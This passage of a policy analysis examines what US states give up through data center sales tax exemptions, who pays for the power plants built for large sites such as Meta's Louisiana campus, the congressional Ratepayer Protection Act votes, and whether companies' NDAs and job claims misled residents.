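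If the company replaces its GPUs every five years at the same price, $819,000 per job works out to about $164,000 a year. For comparison, companies in Virginia reported saving $1.94 billion in sales tax and employing 9,395 people in fiscal 2025, or about $207,000 per job in one year. Virginia's figure is higher, as expected, because the state exempts more than GPUs and companies there were buying equipment for new buildings as well as replacing old machines. The state doesn't check the numbers companies report.

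Virginia does not necessarily pay $207,000 for each job, because the exemption also supports construction work and local tax revenue. And if a site would not have been built in Virginia without the exemption, the state could not have collected sales tax on it anyway.

### What states have given up

The exemptions cost little for years, and then the cost rose quickly. Texas's exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, according to *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026). The cost passed $150 million in 2023 and was on course for at least $1.3 billion in 2026. The Texas Senate Committee on Finance's *Minutes* (2026) give a projection of $3.3 billion for the two-year budget period 2028–29. EnergyCapital HTX reported that the state could lose nearly $8 billion in total from 2026 to 2030.

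Forecasters in several states failed to predict the increase. The Virginia forecast in this table was made in 2016 for an earlier year than the latest cost, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

| State | Forecast | Latest yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $56.6 million for fiscal 2021 | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 |
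| Texas | $130 million for fiscal 2025 | just over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |

Fiscal analysts in Texas originally expected "no significant fiscal impact", according to Warner and Thornton's *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (2026). Ohio's forecasters relied on past costs, which were a poor guide once companies began filling data centers with AI chips. Ohio's total leaves out local sales taxes, which came to another $166.8 million in 2024, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*.

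Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, the value of Virginia's exemption rose by 50%, while employment at participating companies rose by 18%. Five very large companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026).

Levy cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 38 states with some form of sales tax break for data centers. Common Dreams reported that CNBC had counted 42 in mid-2025, including states with no sales tax. There is no reliable national total for the cost of these breaks.

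### Lost revenue in the Ohio study

Scioto Analysis counts lost tax revenue among the costs in its study of Ohio's data centers, but that revenue can't be a large part of the total. The firm forecasts costs of $62 billion from 2027 to 2034 under current policy, including about $41 billion from air pollution and $16 billion from higher electricity prices. That leaves about $5 billion for lost tax revenue and everything else. This is roughly $600 million a year, less than the nearly $1.6 billion that the state exemption alone cost in 2025.

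Scioto Analysis discounts costs in later years and may count only part of the exemption as a loss to Ohioans, which could justify the difference. But if Ohio kept forgoing $1.6 billion a year and could have collected all of it, the costs would rise by at least $8 billion before discounting, and the forecast net benefit of $2.4 billion would become a loss.

### Would the data centers have come anyway?

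The but-for test estimates how much of the investment would not have come without the tax break. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data center investment by companies using Virginia's exemption would have gone to other states without it. JLARC has since used a figure as high as 100%. On this evidence, the companies have a strong reply to the senators.

Virginia's official calculation assumes that 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption. The Department of Taxation reports that companies saved $3.23 billion on purchases in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and estimates that their investments and jobs will bring in $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, a net gain of $2.11 billion. With only 10% of the investment and no exemption, Virginia would have collected $858 million, which is 10% of the $5.35 billion plus sales tax on 10% of the exempt purchases. Under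 that assumption, the exemption leaves the state and its localities about $1.25 billion better off.

A lower but-for figure reverses the result. If only 30% of the investment depended on the exemption, Virginia would have kept the other 70% without it and collected about $6 billion, $3.9 billion more than it does now. The exemption breaks even when about 75% of the investment depends on it.

Justice and Shepherd attributed 30% of Georgia's data center construction to the exemption and estimated that the other 70% would have happened anyway. A 2022 study of the exemption had used JLARC's figure of 90% because the program was too new to have much data. By 2025, Justice and Shepherd had state records on 34 data centers and a commercial database of sites across the country. They built a statistical model that accounts for competing exemptions in neighboring states.

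Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia's exemption lost the state $474 million in revenue in 2025, while the extra economic activity brought in only about $42 million. They count the whole exemption as a loss, which is a little harsh, because they also estimate that 30% of the projects would not have been in Georgia without it. Counting only the other 70% reduces the net loss from $433 million to about $290 million.

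The same study finds that the exemption does more for Georgia's economy than for its treasury. It estimates that each dollar of revenue forgone from 2018 to 2030 adds about $2.86 to the state's output, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. The estimate is probably too high because it comes from an input-output model. Output also includes profits that may go to owners in other states.

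Cardinal News (2026) reported that in JLARC's results, the data center exemption ranked second among Virginia's incentives, with about $6 of labor income for every $1 in exemptions. The exemption's contribution to labor income would be much smaller if far fewer of the projects depended on it.

Independent sources support a low estimate of how much investment at the largest sites depends on tax breaks. Brookings concludes that power, land and fiber lines, not tax breaks, determine where hyperscale campuses go. Site Selection describes these campuses as "largely investments that would have happened anyway".

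Their estimate that incentives equal 2% of construction investment at these campuses seems too low, though. In fiscal 2025, companies using Virginia's exemption saved 4% of their total investment, including servers. At Bernstein's cost figure, a one-gigawatt site with 68% of its investment exempt from a 6% tax would save about $1.4 billion every five years, or $290 million a year. That is about half the annual electricity bill of the site in Epoch AI's model, so a company that cares about the price of power would surely notice the saving.

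Some of the disagreement arises because some people are asking about one state and others about the whole country. People in the industry told Justice and Shepherd that a state's tax break might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one can "kill the deal". But if every state repealed its exemption at the same time, most of the data centers would probably still be built in the United States. A state can therefore sensibly keep an exemption that is wasteful for the country.

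The cost of each additional job also depends heavily on the but-for figure. Suppose sites with 100 permanent jobs receive the $819,000 per job from the basic formula. If 90 of those jobs depend on the exemption, the state loses only the tax revenue tied to the other 10. That is $8.2 million, or $91,000 for each additional job. If only 30 depend on it, the state loses $57.3 million, or $1.9 million for each additional job.

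The Georgia estimate is newer and uses better data than JLARC's 90%, which dates from before the AI boom. Power has also become scarcer since 2019, so companies have fewer places to choose from. But the Georgia estimate comes from one model for one state, and the figure may be much higher for a shared building near a city than for a giant campus. The Times Leader (2026) reported that 10 of 14 Ohio economists surveyed by Scioto Analysis agreed that tax incentives for data centers were not an efficient way to stimulate job growth.

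### What sites still pay in property tax

The companies' best example is Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. They paid $733 million in property taxes there in 2024, a third of the county's property tax revenue, according to an industry-friendly handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives website. That is nearly $1,700 for each of Loudoun's roughly 440,000 residents, and more than half of what the sales tax exemption cost all of Virginia in fiscal 2024.

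Loudoun collects so much partly because it taxes the computers as well as the buildings. When a company replaces old servers, the state and county lose the sales tax on the new ones, but the county taxes that more valuable equipment every year.

Whether local taxes are counted helps explain why critics and officials reach opposite conclusions about the same exemption. In Virginia's official model, local governments receive $3.63 billion of the $5.35 billion in new tax revenue, and the state receives $1.72 billion. The state's revenue covers 53 cents of each dollar of exemption, while state and local revenue together come to about $1.65. Leaving out local taxes could account for most of the loss of 52 to 70 cents per dollar that the AI Now Institute reports for other calculations. The state could in principle offset its shortfall by giving less aid to rich counties like Loudoun, but residents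 of counties without data centers help pay for the exemption and may see little of the benefit.

Few places can expect to do as well as Loudoun. Ohio no longer taxes ordinary business equipment as property, so its local governments can tax only a data center's land and buildings. They usually give up most of the tax on the buildings. A researcher at the University of Virginia's Cooper Center told WYSU (2026) that property tax is where data centers make a real economic difference, but localities often lose the benefit by granting exemptions to attract them.

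WYSU (2025) reported that the Ohio Chamber of Commerce claims the data center industry generated more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue in 2024, but that only $260 million of it came directly from the industry. The rest came from suppliers and from workers' spending. Ohio and its local governments gave up about $720 million in sales tax on data centers that year, so the direct taxes covered little more than a third of that amount.

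Microsoft has given up property tax abatements in St. Joseph County, Indiana, among other places, according to Beecher Local's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* (2026). If abatements aren't needed to attract such projects, counties that still offer them may be giving up tax revenue, the main benefit they stood to gain.

### Repeals, pauses and a new electricity tax

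Bloomberg Government reported that Ohio's legislature voted to end the exemption in its budget for fiscal 2026 and 2027, partly to pay for lower income taxes on people earning more than $100,000, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the change. In May 2026 DeWine, a Republican, paused the exemption for new applicants while a legislative committee studied data centers. He still said the roughly $37 billion of data center investment in 2024 and 2025 was worthwhile. Business groups and unions warned that the pause could send projects to other states.

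The pause won't recover much money soon. State contracts let Amazon keep the exemption at any site it builds in Ohio until at least 2055, and Meta and Google until at least the late 2050s, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). The director of the state's development department suggested trying to renegotiate the contracts, but the companies have little reason to agree.

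Virginia's Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, while the House of Delegates wanted to keep it until 2035 and require cleaner energy in return. The dispute held up the budget for months. Legislators eventually left the exemption unchanged and taxed data centers' electricity use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to The Commonwealth Institute. The tax lasts two years, and the state will return anything it collects above $600 million a year.

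A site that draws 100 MW around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year under the new tax. Even at the $600 million cap, Virginia would recover less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. One advantage of the electricity tax over repeal is that companies with existing sites can't avoid it by buying their next servers for a data center in another state. A legislative panel is due to recommend longer-term changes before the 2027 session.

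Texas could go further and repeal its exemption. Senator Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, called the cost "unsustainable" and said she might file a repeal bill. Governor Greg Abbott also plans to propose changes to tax incentives, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Warner and Thornton, lawyers at the firm, expect the legislature to consider ending the exemption for existing projects as well as new ones when it meets in January 2027. At the finance committee's July hearing, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition defended data centers as long-term investments, Houston Press reported.

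Removing the exemption from existing projects would raise far more money, because those sites will keep buying new chips. It would also be less likely to drive them away, since a company can't easily move a finished building and its power connection. But companies chose Texas on the understanding that the exemption would last up to 20 years, and other companies might trust the state less. In 2024, Georgia's legislature passed a milder bill that would have paused new exemptions, but the governor vetoed it.

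*Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reported in August that repeal could raise the cost of a data center "by upwards of 7%". That looks high for most states. With Virginia's mix of spending, a 6% tax on the 68% of spending that is exempt would add about 4% to the cost of a project, or a little over 3% after the company deducted the tax from its federal taxable income. Reaching 7% would take a combined state and local sales tax rate of more than 10%, which is rare. A company choosing between similar sites on either side of a state line might still be swayed by an increase of 3% or 4%, but that probably wouldn't stop it from building a data center it needs.

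## Who pays for new power plants and lines

A data center can also raise its neighbors' electric bills, depending on whether the company pays enough to cover the plants and lines its utility has to add. The seven companies told the senators they would pay the direct costs of serving their sites, but none agreed to pay for everything a utility builds because of them. In the report's Louisiana example, one power plant purchase could add $8 to $13 a month to an average customer's bill. Across about a million customers, that is roughly two to three times the likely combined pay of the 500 permanent workers Meta promised.

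### How a new plant reaches everyone's bill

In much of the country, one utility has a monopoly in its area and a state commission sets its prices. When the utility builds a power plant, the commission decides whether the spending was reasonable. If it was, the utility can recover the cost, plus a profit, over the plant's life. Utilities typically recover these costs through the rates they charge all users, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senators Investigate Role of A.I. Data Centers in Rising Electricity Costs* (2025).

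Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a gas plant that should last 25 years, and the commission allows an 8% return on the part of the price customers haven't yet paid off. In the first year, customers pay $40 million toward the price and an $80 million return, or $120 million before fuel and staff. The return shrinks as they pay off the plant, but over 25 years they pay about $2 billion. If the plant's main customer is a data center that closes after 15 years, other customers owe the remaining $400 million of the original price, unless the data center agreed in its contract to cover it.

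A big new customer can also lower other customers' bills, because it helps pay for plants and lines that already exist. In the example below, existing customers use 20 million megawatt-hours a year. A data center then adds 5 million, equal to a constant draw of about 570 MW, and the utility charges everyone the same rate.

| | Before the data center | Cheap new supply | Expensive new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
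| Yearly cost of existing plants and lines | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of new plants and lines | none | $150 million | $350 million |
| Cost per megawatt-hour | $50 | $46 | $54 |
| Data center's yearly payment | none | $230 million | $270 million |
| Change in the bill of a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month | none | $4 lower | $4 higher |

If new supply is cheap, the data center pays $80 million a year more than the new equipment costs, and other customers save. If it is expensive, the data center pays $80 million too little, and other customers make up the difference. The expensive case is a real risk because customers have already paid off much of the cost of many older plants.

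Power bills can rise even where no utility builds anything. In regions with competitive power markets, a jump in demand raises the price all buyers pay for scarce supply, and a rule about who pays for new plants and lines would do little to prevent that. Blumenthal's March letters cite a Reuters report that power costs soared as data center demand rose in the region run by PJM, the country's biggest grid operator.

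### Direct costs and everything else

The direct cost of serving a site includes the electricity it uses, its substation and the line that connects it to the grid. Under the senators' principle, a company would also pay for a power plant or a long-distance line many miles away if the utility would not have needed it without the site. This is the same but-for test used for tax breaks.

According to InternetUA, the companies replied that new plants and lines can also be useful to other customers. They often are, since a new line may make the supply to nearby towns more reliable, and a new plant may let the utility close an old one. If a utility would have needed a plant in 2036 anyway and a data center makes it build one in 2030, the data center has caused six years of extra cost, not the whole cost of the plant.

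But a benefit to other customers from a new plant doesn't mean they should pay an equal share of its cost. They didn't ask for the plant, and a fair charge would be no more than they would have spent without the data center. The companies' argument is also weaker where data centers account for most of the growth in demand. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Duke Energy projects data centers and other large users will make up more than 80% of the new demand it must meet in North Carolina.

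Where new supply is cheap, a company's ordinary bill already covers the new equipment, so accepting the senators' principle would cost it nothing extra. The refusal matters only where supply is expensive. All seven companies may expect expensive supply to be common, or they may not want to make an open-ended promise whose cost depends on a utility's decisions.

### What the companies promised in January

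Google promised to pay for any new grid infrastructure its growth requires. In its January letter, it also committed to paying for all the electricity it uses and to "contributing to other costs associated with growth", as quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Contributing to a cost can mean paying only part of it, so the senators had reason to ask which promise applied.

Google also said it pays for its peak demand. That commitment is useful because a utility has to build enough capacity for the moment when its customers draw the most power. If a company paid only for the electricity it used, others could have to pay for the capacity kept ready for it.

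Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix were among the companies that supported separate rate classes for data centers. A rate class is a group of customers with its own prices, so a commission can charge data centers for a new plant without charging households. Warren's office called this a reversal by the industry and pointed out that Google had described such a class as "discriminatory" in December 2024. But the office didn't name Google among the new supporters, so the example doesn't show that any individual company changed its position.

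The senators complained that the companies gave little detail on how they would cover their full share of infrastructure costs, and that some didn't address the question at all. Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* also reported that the companies hadn't explained this. The companies didn't disclose the rates they pay either, so nobody outside the utility and its regulator can tell whether a site is closer to the cheap or the expensive case in the table.

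The senators are right to object to relying on rate classes alone, because a class sets prices only for customers who stay. A utility can protect other customers from the costs of an abandoned site by requiring a deposit, a minimum monthly payment or a fee for leaving early. But Van Hollen went too far when he claimed that the companies were beginning to acknowledge that their data centers raise other people's bills. A company can promise to pay its share while insisting that it already does, which is roughly Amazon's position.

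### Entergy's power plants and Meta's campus

In Louisiana, the utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant in Richland Parish, where Meta is planning its $50 billion campus. Analysts consider the campus the main reason for the purchase, but Meta denies responsibility for the cost. InternetUA doesn't name the analysts or the source of the $8 to $13 a month estimate. The source matters because a figure from Entergy's own filings would deserve more weight than one from an opponent of the deal.

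The size of the estimate is believable. Entergy has roughly a million customers in Louisiana, so $96 to $156 a year from each would total about $96 million to $156 million a year. In the earlier example, a $1 billion plant cost customers $120 million in its first year. The estimate therefore fits a plant worth about $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion if Meta paid none of the cost, but it could also fit a more expensive plant if Meta paid part.

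The analysts' explanation seems more likely than Meta's, because few other customers could add close to 4,500 MW of demand. But Meta could still be right that it isn't the cause. Entergy may need the plant for other new customers or to replace older plants, and the plant's location proves little because electricity flows across the whole grid. Confirming the analysts' explanation would require Entergy's forecast of what it would have needed without the campus.

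The purchase is also only a small part of Entergy's plans. The utility intends to build 10 new gas plants to serve Meta, according to IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026). In August, Arbaje wrote in *Meta hides data center info as it pushes more risks* (2026) that the campus's expansion could require seven additional plants, so the other three were presumably for the original project. New Orleans television station WWL put the cost of the whole build-out at $20 billion in a story cited in Harress's *Louisiana testimony raises doubts about Entergy promises of Mississippi data center savings* (2026).

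The best evidence of a risk to other customers is testimony from an Entergy executive, who Harress reports acknowledged under oath in October that customers have no guarantee of savings and could have to bear part of the cost. Entergy has consistently told customers in neighboring Mississippi that data centers will help keep their rates down, so the executive had little reason to exaggerate. The testimony doesn't confirm the $8 to $13, and the lack of a guarantee isn't a forecast of losses. But even a small share of $20 billion would be noticeable. If other customers bore 5% of it, they would pay about $120 million in the first year, or $10 a month each, on the same assumptions as for the $1 billion plant.

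Cathy Kunkel, a consultant for IEEFA, also found that Entergy's gas plants for Meta could raise customers' bills and expose them to further financial risks (White, 2026, *Report warns Meta’s power build-out could drive up Entergy customers’ bills*). Meta has pledged to shield customers from these costs, but critics say nobody could enforce the pledge (Lowe, 2026, *Critics call Meta’s ratepayer protection pledge a ‘meaningless piece of paper’*). Energy advocates have since gone to court over the plants (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*). They complain, among other things, that the campus's energy demands are undisclosed. Entergy's power contract with Meta is also secret, so outsiders can't check whether its terms support the pledge.

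### The bill beside the local benefits

Meta has promised 500 permanent jobs in Richland Parish. If each paid $100,000 a year, the average for Virginia's data centers, the workers would earn $50 million a year in total. The extra $96 million to $156 million a year on Entergy's bills would equal $192,000 to $312,000 per job. Virginia's sales tax exemption costs about $207,000 per job, so the electricity charge for this one plant could be as large a burden as a generous tax break.

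The comparison leaves out the construction work and any property tax Meta pays, and a larger campus may well employ more than 500 people. The campus would need roughly 1,000 to 1,600 workers at that pay to match the extra charges. Even then, most of the jobs and local taxes would go to Richland Parish and its neighbors, while customers across Entergy's Louisiana territory would pay the higher bills.

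Scioto Analysis forecasts that higher electricity prices will cost Ohio $16 billion from 2027 to 2034. That averages $2 billion a year, more than the nearly $1.6 billion that the state's sales tax exemption cost in 2025. If the forecast is roughly right, electricity, the senators' original subject, matters at least as much as the tax break on GPUs.

It is much harder to say what data centers have added to bills nationally. Representative Kathy Castor of Florida, a Democrat, said in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks* (Castor, 2026) that electric bills had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half, but data centers caused only part of that. Blumenthal's letters also cite a Guardian article that attributes a 10% rise in household bills to tariffs and cuts to clean energy support. In *AI data centers*, Neuman (2026) found it difficult to determine how much residential customers pay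 for data centers or how much they benefit from them.

### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Castor and Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, led a House bill that comes close to the senators' principle. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have required each state's utility regulator to consider making large customers pay the "full, incremental cost" of the upgrades that serve them, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. The bill would have added this standard to a 1978 federal law that already lists others for states to consider.

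The committee narrowed the bill in July before approving it 52 to 0. BTW Media reported that the amended version covered only data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW at one site or campus, and that states would also consider requiring financial assurances from them. These could protect other customers if a company abandoned its site. The threshold would have excluded all of Equinix's ordinary US data centers, the largest of which is 35 MW, but included the giant campuses that cause most of the concern.

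States would only have had to consider the standard. They would have had a year to begin and two years to finish, and could then have rejected it, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). A state that adopted it would still have had to decide how much of a shared plant's cost counts as a data center's incremental cost, the question the companies and the senators disagree about.

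The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on 16 September. Republicans then tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can stop. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected that it didn't go far enough and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. On 30 September the Senate voted 57 to 43 in favor of taking up the bill, three votes short of the 60 needed. InternetUA reverses this tally, reporting 57 senators against.

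Four Democrats voted in favor: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock. All 100 senators voted, so Warren, Van Hollen and Blumenthal must have been among the 43 against. A week later, the three senators published a report complaining that companies would not pay for the infrastructure they make necessary.

Democrats said they opposed the bill because it was too weak. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, called it "toothless" and said the law should require data centers to cover their costs. KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* reported that the Democrats' own bill, the GRID Savings Act, would make large data centers pay the full cost of any grid upgrades they need. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused the Democrats of denying his party a win in an election year.

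Schumer was right about what the bill would do, since a state could have met its requirements without changing anything. But nearly every House Democrat had accepted it, and blocking it left no federal standard for the time being. Both parties also had the election in mind. Republicans took up the bill at the request of Jon Husted, who was trailing in his Ohio race, and Schumer said they knew it would fail.

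The Senate returned to the issue after the election, voting 73 to 25 on 9 November to begin debate on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a much broader bill that would also speed up federal approval of energy projects. One provision would require data center developers to pay for the power and grid improvements their sites need. Greenwood lists Warren and Van Hollen, but not Blumenthal, among the 25 who voted no. The two may have objected to the faster approvals or other parts of the bill, so their votes don't show that they oppose the developer payment requirement.

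## What was kept from the public, and whether it misled

According to press accounts of the senators' report, developers stressed construction jobs, and several companies then withheld full figures on permanent staff. The accounts don't cite a false statement about permanent jobs by any of the seven companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also used nondisclosure agreements, which kept other parts of their deals from residents. All but Meta have since promised to stop using them. That should help residents find out who wants to build near them, but it won't give them the number of jobs.

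### What the companies told the senators about staff

Neither InternetUA nor Tom's Hardware identifies which companies gave the investigators the ratio of one permanent worker per megawatt and which withheld full figures. InternetUA gives no reason for the refusals. One company may have done both, by reporting an average for all its sites but refusing to list the staff at each.

An average is only a partial answer, because it can hide the number a particular county needs. Suppose a company has nine buildings that each draw 20 MW and employ 50 people, plus a 500 MW campus with 230 workers. In total, it has 680 workers and 680 MW, an average of one job per megawatt. But the campus has less than half a job per megawatt, so a county that relied on the average would expect 500 workers there instead of 230.

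The January letters, written before the senators asked for staff numbers, don't supply the missing figures. Meta and Amazon wrote of "thousands" of jobs, Microsoft and CoreWeave wrote of "hundreds", and Digital Realty gave no figure for its own staff. Neither outlet reports a staff figure from Google or Equinix.

Vague answers were understandable in January, when the subject was electricity, but the later refusals are harder to excuse. Guards at a data center check everyone who enters, so a company that runs its own building could use its access records to count its regular workers, including contractors. Only the landlords, Equinix and Digital Realty, have the excuse that tenants send in their own technicians.

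### What public records show

Most of the useful public figures come from tax exemption programs. A company that promises jobs in return for an exemption usually has to report the number of jobs to the state, which may publish the results. Illinois and Virginia both publish statewide totals, but residents can't use these to find out how many people work at a nearby site. Virginia also doesn't check what companies report.

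Audits are better evidence than companies' own reports, but they can be slow. Texas had audited only about one in seven of its qualified data centers by July 2026.

Food & Water Watch added up official announcements for Virginia, using data from the state's economic development agency, and got 5,400 permanent jobs, assuming that every data center opened and hired as announced. The group considered this too low, because the agency's data may miss some data centers and expansions, and used federal employment data to reach a higher figure. JLARC's estimate, which includes contractors, was over 8,000. The announcements may be incomplete, but there is no sign in them that developers in Virginia routinely inflated their permanent jobs.

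The same work explains why Food & Water Watch's national estimate is so low. The group assumed that Virginia has about a third of the country's capacity, which implies roughly 15,300 MW nationwide. Its estimate of 23,000 jobs then works out to about 1.5 per megawatt, close to JLARC's ratio for Virginia. The ratio falls to 0.9 only if one uses CoreWeave's much higher estimate of national capacity.

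Subsidy registers have larger gaps. Good Jobs First's national database of company subsidies can list only what governments disclose, and states often keep a company's sales tax records confidential. Residents can request the incentive agreement under a public records law, but most of these laws exempt trade secrets, and companies interpret that term broadly.

In September SpaceX sued Texas and Grimes County to prevent the release of details about the tax breaks it is receiving for a chip factory in the county (Spivack, 2026, *Elon Musk and the secrecy industrial complex*). Residents had requested the records, and the state attorney general's office had concluded that many of the details should be public. SpaceX argued, among other things, that releasing them would harm its market position. The factory isn't a data center, but a data center company could make the same claim about its staffing.

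### From first approach to public vote

Near the start of a project, a developer usually contacts a county's economic development staff, often under a code name, and asks them to sign an NDA before it shares its plans. The two sides then discuss land, water, power and taxes. By the time residents receive notice of a public hearing, officials may have worked on the project for a year or more. Residents can read the zoning application, but it may not name the company that will use the site. Public Citizen argues that NDAs keep projects hidden until developers have secured their permits, subsidies and approvals.

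One of the best-documented cases is Project Blue in Pima County, Arizona. The county signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, on 1 March 2023. According to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026), the county could not even reveal that the talks existed without the company's written consent, unless public records law required it. The file name of the county's copy suggests that the agreement runs until March 2028.

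The county's supervisors voted to sell land for the project in June 2025, more than two years after the county signed. Reporters identified Amazon as the intended user in July. In August, after strong public opposition, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site. The secrecy probably delayed the opposition but didn't prevent it.

Elsewhere, residents have had less influence. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* that several local and state officials had signed NDAs over a project in Boyce, Louisiana, and that the news surprised residents. Construction was under way by July. NDAs are also common in Virginia, the largest data center market. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* cites a count in which 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with existing, approved or proposed data centers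 had one.

Developers argue that NDAs help them avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. This is a reasonable concern early on, since an official who knows that a large company is about to build could, for example, profit by trading shares in a local utility. But a public announcement would solve the problem just as well, because the information would no longer be private. The argument can therefore justify a few months of silence while a company buys land, but not silence until after a vote.

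Developers rarely need to hide job promises, because those promises help them win approval. An NDA can therefore leave residents hearing about the jobs but not what their county or utility will give up to get them.

### Who has given up the agreements

The senators' account of company policy was out of date within two weeks. Cooter (2026) reported in *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans* that Google had also dropped local NDAs by 23 October. According to Focal News' *Amazon, Microsoft, Google to end NDAs with local governments on data centers* (2026), Google plans to "eliminate the use of NDAs with state and local governments", which goes further than no longer requiring officials to sign them.

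| Company | Position in the senators' report | Latest known position | Agreements already signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | would stop requiring NDAs from local governments | stopped using them, as announced in March | ending them, including those with municipal utilities |
| Amazon | had announced a similar policy | stopped using them with government agencies | had not said by early October |
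| Google | declined to give them up | will eliminate them | unknown |
| Meta | declined to give them up | reviewing its use of them | unknown |

InternetUA's summary gives no position for CoreWeave, Digital Realty or Equinix.

How existing agreements are treated matters because many current projects began under one. If Pima County's agreement does run until 2028 and Amazon hasn't released the county, it may still apply. Another gap is that technology companies often rely on a separate developer to find land and win approval. If that developer signs its own NDA with the county, the technology company can keep its promise and residents still won't know which company is coming.

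Officials can also withhold information without an NDA. In Georgia, reporters obtained a development agreement with the Douglasville-Douglas County Water and Sewer Authority in which even the company's name was blacked out. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) described page after page of redactions in a Google agreement with the same authority. Focal News reported that some of the redactions covered water use. If the authority was relying on a trade secret exemption, ending NDAs won't make the redacted text public.

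Several people could claim credit for the companies' change of mind about NDAs, including Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. He sent the companies letters about NDAs on 29 September, according to Political Wire. Amazon announced its new policy three days later, Google changed its own within about three weeks, and Meta began a review.

The timing suggests that Raskin's letters helped, but Amazon probably needed more than three days to prepare its announcement. Microsoft acted six months before the letters and wasn't sent one. The three senators were also asking about NDAs, and protests had given developers a reason to be less secretive. Focal News links the pledges to WSB-TV's investigation and dates them to the week of 12 November, which is too late for at least Microsoft's and Amazon's original announcements.

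In December, Raskin also questioned SpaceXAI about NDAs covering data center projects in Memphis, Tennessee, and neighboring Southaven, Mississippi, according to Common Dreams' *After Pushing Other Tech Giants to Drop Data Center NDAs* (2026).

### Whether "misleading" is the right word

A company can mislead people with a false statement, or with true facts that leave a false impression. It is more debatable whether a company can also mislead them by refusing to answer. American securities law, which protects investors rather than residents, makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements, but that a half-truth can.

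There is little evidence of false statements about permanent jobs. The Illinois projects fell only 10% short of the jobs they promised, which is well within the range of honest error. The shortfalls in required jobs that auditors found at four or more Texas sites are more serious. But a broken promise is a false statement only if the company didn't expect to keep it when making it, and a headcount audit can't show what the company expected. It's also unclear whether any of the seven companies owns those sites.

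The evidence of selective statements is stronger. Digital Realty's claim that the industry supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023 matches PwC's total, so it isn't false. But nearly all of those jobs are outside data centers, and the claim is almost no help in estimating how many jobs one site will bring.

Meta's January letter is a milder case. Its "thousands" of operational jobs are believable across all the company's sites. But the letter is selective, because Meta gave an exact number only for the temporary construction jobs. Readers would have very little idea of how many jobs remain after construction ends.

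It is fair for a developer to stress construction jobs, since construction can be about half the work a site provides over two decades. But the developer misleads the public by leaving out how long the jobs last, or by adding temporary and permanent jobs together. An announcement of "1,600 jobs" at a site with 1,500 builders and 100 permanent workers would be true but would give most people the wrong idea.

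Developers often report construction and permanent jobs separately, which is the best defense against the charge that they conceal how few jobs will last. The published figures for Meta's Nebraska site separate construction jobs from operations jobs. Meta in Richland Parish and Amazon in northwest Louisiana also gave specific numbers for permanent jobs. Anyone who read these announcements could see that the permanent workforce would be small for the money invested, so the defense is a good one, at least for these projects.

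A hiring promise made before construction doesn't resolve the complaint about withheld staff numbers, because only a count of the people who work at the site afterward shows whether the company kept its word. A refusal to answer senators in 2026 makes the industry's claims harder to check, but it can't have misled a county board that voted in 2024.

Blumenthal went further in the March letters to utility regulators, writing that companies "have sought to conceal the impact of their operations". The NDAs support this claim for energy, water and taxes. They are much weaker evidence that companies tried to conceal job numbers, since some volunteered a low ratio to the investigators.

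Critics of the industry don't always meet the same standard. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Brief Offers Roadmap for States to Fight Back*, state policy director Pat Garofalo says some projects bring communities higher utility bills and "maybe a few dozen temporary jobs". A few dozen is about right for the permanent jobs at many smaller sites, but far too low for a typical construction crew.

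On this evidence, most of the companies' job claims are better described as selective than misleading. They were misleading when a developer publicized the jobs while an NDA kept the tax and power terms secret until after the vote, because residents had true information about the benefits but couldn't compare them with the costs.

### What could force companies to disclose staff numbers

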